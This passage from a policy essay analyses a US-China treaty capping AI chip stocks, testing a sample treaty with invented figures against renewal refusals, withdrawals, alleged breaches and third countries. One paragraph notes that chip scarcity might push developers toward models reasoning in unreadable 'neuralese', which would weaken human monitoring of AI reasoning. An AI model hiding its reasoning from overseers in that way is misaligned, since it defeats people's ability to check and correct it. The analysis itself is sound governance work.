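Shared keys would not stop sabotage either. A thief who copied the Chinese key could forge permissions and keep American chips running after China had tried to stop them. A saboteur who blocked the real messages could stop American chips and let Beijing take the blame. The two governments would need spare keys, several routes for the messages and a direct line for checking whether a stop was deliberate, and would have to test all of these regularly.

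Making the first response reversible would help most. A government that suspected a violation could withhold permission from a tenth of its rival's new chips for three days while inspectors investigated. If the suspicion was wrong, the rival would lose some computing time, so a leader would find it much easier to act. Plan A has no such intermediate steps. An AI Futures Project author replied to the online critic that the team had debated how much structure to add, thought the loose version was already much better than no deal, and would welcome a better one. A real violator could use the three days to copy its models or prepare its defences, so a gentle first step suits the first years of a deal, when an intelligence explosion would still take weeks or months, much better than the last ones.

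Military chips may be the hardest exception to write. Neither government would let its rival switch off the computers that guide its missiles or analyse its intelligence, or let foreign inspectors examine them. If the treaty exempted a percentage of compute, the exemption would grow with the total. One percent of the scenario's 2040 stock would be 100 times all the compute in the world in 2030. A fixed number is safer, but a government could use even 100,000 exempt chips to break a tight limit on training runs within hours. The governments could restrict exempt chips to hardware that runs finished models and can't train new ones. This hardware is one of the devices Kokotajlo still wants engineers to build, and the inspectors would have to check it before the chips went to a military base.

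### Holding or shrinking the stock instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban new compute and new chip factories, and to let AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be no new compute to remove, and if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would not start with 10,000 times as many chips. Forethought also argues that freezing the stock first keeps more options open, because governments could still build more compute if they later found that they needed it, though that would take a while. If they instead let the stock grow and later found that they could not destroy it reliably, they would have to persuade companies and voters to give up something enormously valuable.

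The case for growing compute is that it allows safer designs, because developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text. If chips are scarce, they may need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't follow. Forethought accepts this argument, and also that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. It would respond by improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware. It leans towards freezing hardware first, but isn't sure.

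Freezing the stock of compute would not be enough by itself. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, more than the 10,000-fold growth in chips that worries Forethought. The parties would have to slow software progress too, or the potential for a sudden advance would still build up. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a version in which governments rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and expect algorithms to improve more slowly as a result. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

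Governments could shrink the stock of chips without destroying any, because chips wear out. If chips last four years and each country may replace only four of every five that fail, both stocks fall by about 5% a year, to around 60% of their starting level after ten years. Inspectors would mainly have to watch the factories. The decline would be far too slow to stop a violation in progress, but no one would have to trigger it, and neither side would gain by going first.

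A frozen or shrinking stock of compute would be harder to sell in Beijing. Plan A takes China from a tenth of America's compute to more than half and lets it benefit from every American lab's published research. Forethought counts this as one of the plan's dangers, since China might win a race that followed a collapse, and would prefer a version that keeps the present balance. Freezing or shrinking the stock would keep that balance, but it would also remove most of what China stands to gain from signing.

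## Testing a full set of clauses

A clause that works well alone can fail if a party can use another clause to get around it. The sample treaty below combines one version of each clause to show such conflicts. It is an illustration, not a recommendation, and its figures are invented.

### The sample treaty

1. From January 1, 2028, the United States keeps at most 10 million H100-equivalents and China at most 4 million, whether installed or in storage. Each may replace chips that wear out.
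2. These limits last until December 31, 2032.
3. The parties meet by July 1, 2031, to decide whether to renew the limits for another five years. Renewal requires the consent of both.
4. If the parties have not agreed to renew by December 31, 2032, the limits continue for twelve months.
5. Each party may then add up to 2 million H100-equivalents a year in 2034, 2035 and 2036. After that, no limit applies.
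6. While any limit applies, inspectors count each party's chips and its output of AI chips, processors and memory. They continue to count output until December 31, 2039.
7. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The limits end twelve months after the other party receives written notice. During those months, the departing party may not begin building any data centre above 10 megawatts.

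The notice period in Article 7 runs from the day the notice arrives, which leaves little room to argue about when it began. The wording follows UNEP's *Output text of the Legal Drafting Group for consideration by the Committee* (2025), part of a draft UN convention. The size limit for new sites comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but might miss smaller ones.

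Koopmanschap and Barten also explain that counting factory output is useful because inspectors who track every new chip need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. They might not have to enter the factories. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles as they left. Scher and colleagues warn that this is harder with chips, because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside.

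The tests use the building rates from earlier examples. Once the limits end, a well-prepared China adds 9 million H100-equivalents a year and the United States adds 3 million. American companies that get no warning need a year to restart. This is a bad case for the United States, and the Chinese rate is well beyond China's present capacity.

### Both sides renew

At the conference in July 2031, each government learns that the other wants to continue. They exchange notes, and the limits run until the end of 2037. Both may keep replacing old chips, and neither has to prepare for a race. The United States gains more because it keeps its lead of 6 million. If China refused a third term, it could not catch up before the end of 2042.

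China would want something in return for renewing, but Articles 4 and 5 reduce what it can ask for. If the limits lapsed in 2032 and China kept up its pace, it would have 49 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2037. If it refused to renew under the sample treaty, it would have 19 million by then. By renewing, China would therefore give up 15 million H100-equivalents instead of 45 million.

The two governments could also make renewal more valuable to both. Gan considers a pause in AI development during which both countries carry out the same safety research and let each other verify it. In that example, the pause can hold for about 25 months instead of 19, because cooperation becomes safer and cheating less tempting. The exact gain depends on invented payoffs, but Washington could offer this concession without giving China any chips.

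### One side refuses to renew

Suppose China announces at the conference that it will not renew.

- **July 2031 to December 2033:** Both stocks stay frozen. Each country may put up buildings, connect them to the grid and store unfinished processors, which Article 1 does not count. Washington has two and a half years to prepare before any limit rises.
- **2034 to 2036:** Each country adds 2 million a year. The United States reaches 16 million and China 10 million.
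- **2037:** The limits are gone, and China draws level at the end of the year. Inspectors in the factories would see its output rise as it happened.
- **2038 and 2039:** China is ahead, and Washington can still see how fast it is building.

The United States gains four years, because China would have drawn level at the end of 2033 under a plain expiry. If China could add only 5 million a year, it would draw level at the end of 2039, the day the inspectors leave the factories.

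China could also say nothing until the last day of 2032. The United States would lose eighteen months of warning, but the limits would continue for another year, which is how long American companies need to restart.

The same articles would hurt the United States if it became the faster builder. Suppose it could add 6 million a year while China could add only 5 million, and it refused to renew because of that advantage. At the end of 2036, its lead would still be 6 million, when it could have been 10 million.

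### One side withdraws and alleges a breach

Suppose in March 2030 American analysts suspect China of running a secret data centre. How soon they would notice it depends on its size. Satellites would probably find a 30-megawatt site, but several 5-megawatt sites might pass for ordinary buildings. Analysts can learn more from sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies should do better.

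Inspectors can deter violations without catching every one. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough, because a government that is caught ends up in the open race it had hoped to avoid. That chance would deter a government that goes by its average result, but one willing to gamble would succeed about two times in three. A slow response also shortens the pause that can hold, from 19 months if the other side restarts at once to 11 if restarting takes two months.

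The sample treaty has no procedure for the period between a suspicion and a withdrawal. An online critic of the AI Futures Project finds a similar gap in Plan A. In that scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban on both sides. The critic objects that agreements are supposed to narrow what governments have to bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures do. The criticism fairly applies to the sample treaty too. Scher and colleagues would give the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days.

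Without such a procedure, Washington can only protest or give notice of withdrawal. If it gives notice, Article 7 bars it from beginning a large data centre for twelve months, while China, which is not withdrawing, may begin as many as it likes. If American companies then need another year to build, China draws level eight months after the limits end, even though it committed the breach.

The ban would restrain China less if China left on a false accusation, because it could begin building its sites a month before giving notice. It would then catch up twelve months after the limits ended, compared with eighteen months if it had begun no sites and built the first ones in four months. The ban therefore delays a government that leaves in response to a surprise more than one that has planned its exit.

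Either government might also claim that the other's breach allowed it to suspend the treaty at once, as both did with the INF Treaty. If China suspended the treaty without warning, it would overtake the United States in eight months.

Article 7 also offers a way around Articles 4 and 5. If China refuses to renew, it draws level with the United States at the end of 2037, but if it gives notice of withdrawal on January 1, 2032, citing some extraordinary event, it draws level at the end of 2033. The staged ending protects the United States only if China cares enough about its reputation not to use this shortcut. Drafters could close this shortcut by making a withdrawing party follow the same yearly steps. A government should be exempt from the steps, and from the ban on new sites, if inspectors have confirmed that the other side broke the treaty.

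### A third country nears the cap

Suppose that a country outside the treaty has 3 million H100-equivalents and adds 4 million a year. It passes China's ceiling in three months and the American ceiling in 21. Both governments should foresee this from chip sales and satellite images.

The two governments can raise both ceilings whenever they agree. An equal increase would preserve the American lead, but the United States would have little reason to act quickly and might demand something in return for its consent. China could instead give notice, which would end the limits after twelve months. The third country would have 7 million by then, and China would need about seven more months to catch up, having been behind for 16 months in total. The United States would lose as well, because the treaty would have ended over a country that was still 3 million behind the United States.

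The third country gains most, and China has reason to leave before the United States does because its ceiling is lower. Negotiating a very unequal freeze in America's favor also makes the treaty easier for a third country to break.

A rule that treats silence as consent might help. Under Article XIV of MIRI's earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a change that the executive council recommends takes effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days. The ceilings could then rise at about the time the third country passed China. But one objection would still block the change, so an increase that either government can trigger alone would be more reliable.

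### Changing one clause at a time

Each row after the first changes one clause and keeps the others. China has its sites ready in every case, and in the last column it gives notice at once.

| Version | China refuses to renew at the 2031 conference | China withdraws | A third country passes China's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample treaty | Level with the US at the end of 2037 | Level 24 months after giving notice | China behind it for 16 months |
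| No end date | No renewal to refuse | 24 months | 16 months |
| Four months' notice | End of 2037 | 12 months | Under 2 months |
| Limits lapse by default | End of 2033 | 24 months | 16 months |

Without an end date, Washington no longer needs Beijing's consent every five years. But the yearly steps begin only after a term ends, so removing the end date removes them too. A government that wants to leave can then use only Article 7, which ends every limit after a year, so the treaty could end more abruptly than one with a five-year term.

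The post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* warns that if a permanent pause collapsed, the race might resume in a worse political climate. A long pause also gives a secret project more time to catch up, but so does a five-year treaty that the parties keep renewing.

Four months' notice almost solves China's problem with the third country, but it makes it much harder for the United States to respond if China withdraws. American companies would restart eight months after the limits ended, just as China caught up.

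If the limits lapse by default, the yearly steps disappear because there is no limit left to raise, and China draws level four years earlier. If China had promised to renew and changed its mind on the last day, it would draw level even sooner, around the end of August 2033. With the steps but no extra year, it would draw level at the end of 2036, so the steps account for three of the four years. Drafters who could keep only Article 4 or Article 5 should therefore keep Article 5.

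### Signs that a clause is failing

Any one sign in this table can have an innocent explanation, but several together in the last two years of a term would be a good reason to start preparing.

| Warning sign | Clause at risk | Innocent explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished buildings with power but no chips | Yearly steps (Article 5) | Investors built too much | Include them in estimates of how fast the other side could build |
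| More than about ten weeks' supply of stored chips, processors or memory | Ceilings (Article 1) | Insurance against export controls | Count stored parts as if they were finished chips |
| Many new sites just below 10 megawatts | Ban on new sites (Article 7) | Limited local power | Treat sites with the same owner or power supply as one |
| A rush to begin large sites before the renewal conference | Renewal (Article 3) | Growing demand for ordinary computing | Ask for an explanation and speed up power contracts at home |
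| A second or third extension of a few months | Renewal (Article 3) | A new text is nearly ready | Offer a full term, or let the automatic extra year begin |
| Long disputes over which inspectors may enter a site | Inspections (Article 6) | Military or commercial secrets | Use inspectors whom both governments approved in advance |
| Factories report more chips than the owners declare | Inspections (Article 6) | Broken chips or late paperwork | Count every chip until inspectors certify its destruction, as Scher and colleagues propose |
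| Public accusations with no request for an inspection | Withdrawal (Article 7) | Protecting an intelligence source | Offer an inspection at once |
| A third country buys more chips than it has power to run | Ceilings (Article 1) | New power stations are on the way | Find out where the chips are, and prepare an equal increase in both ceilings |
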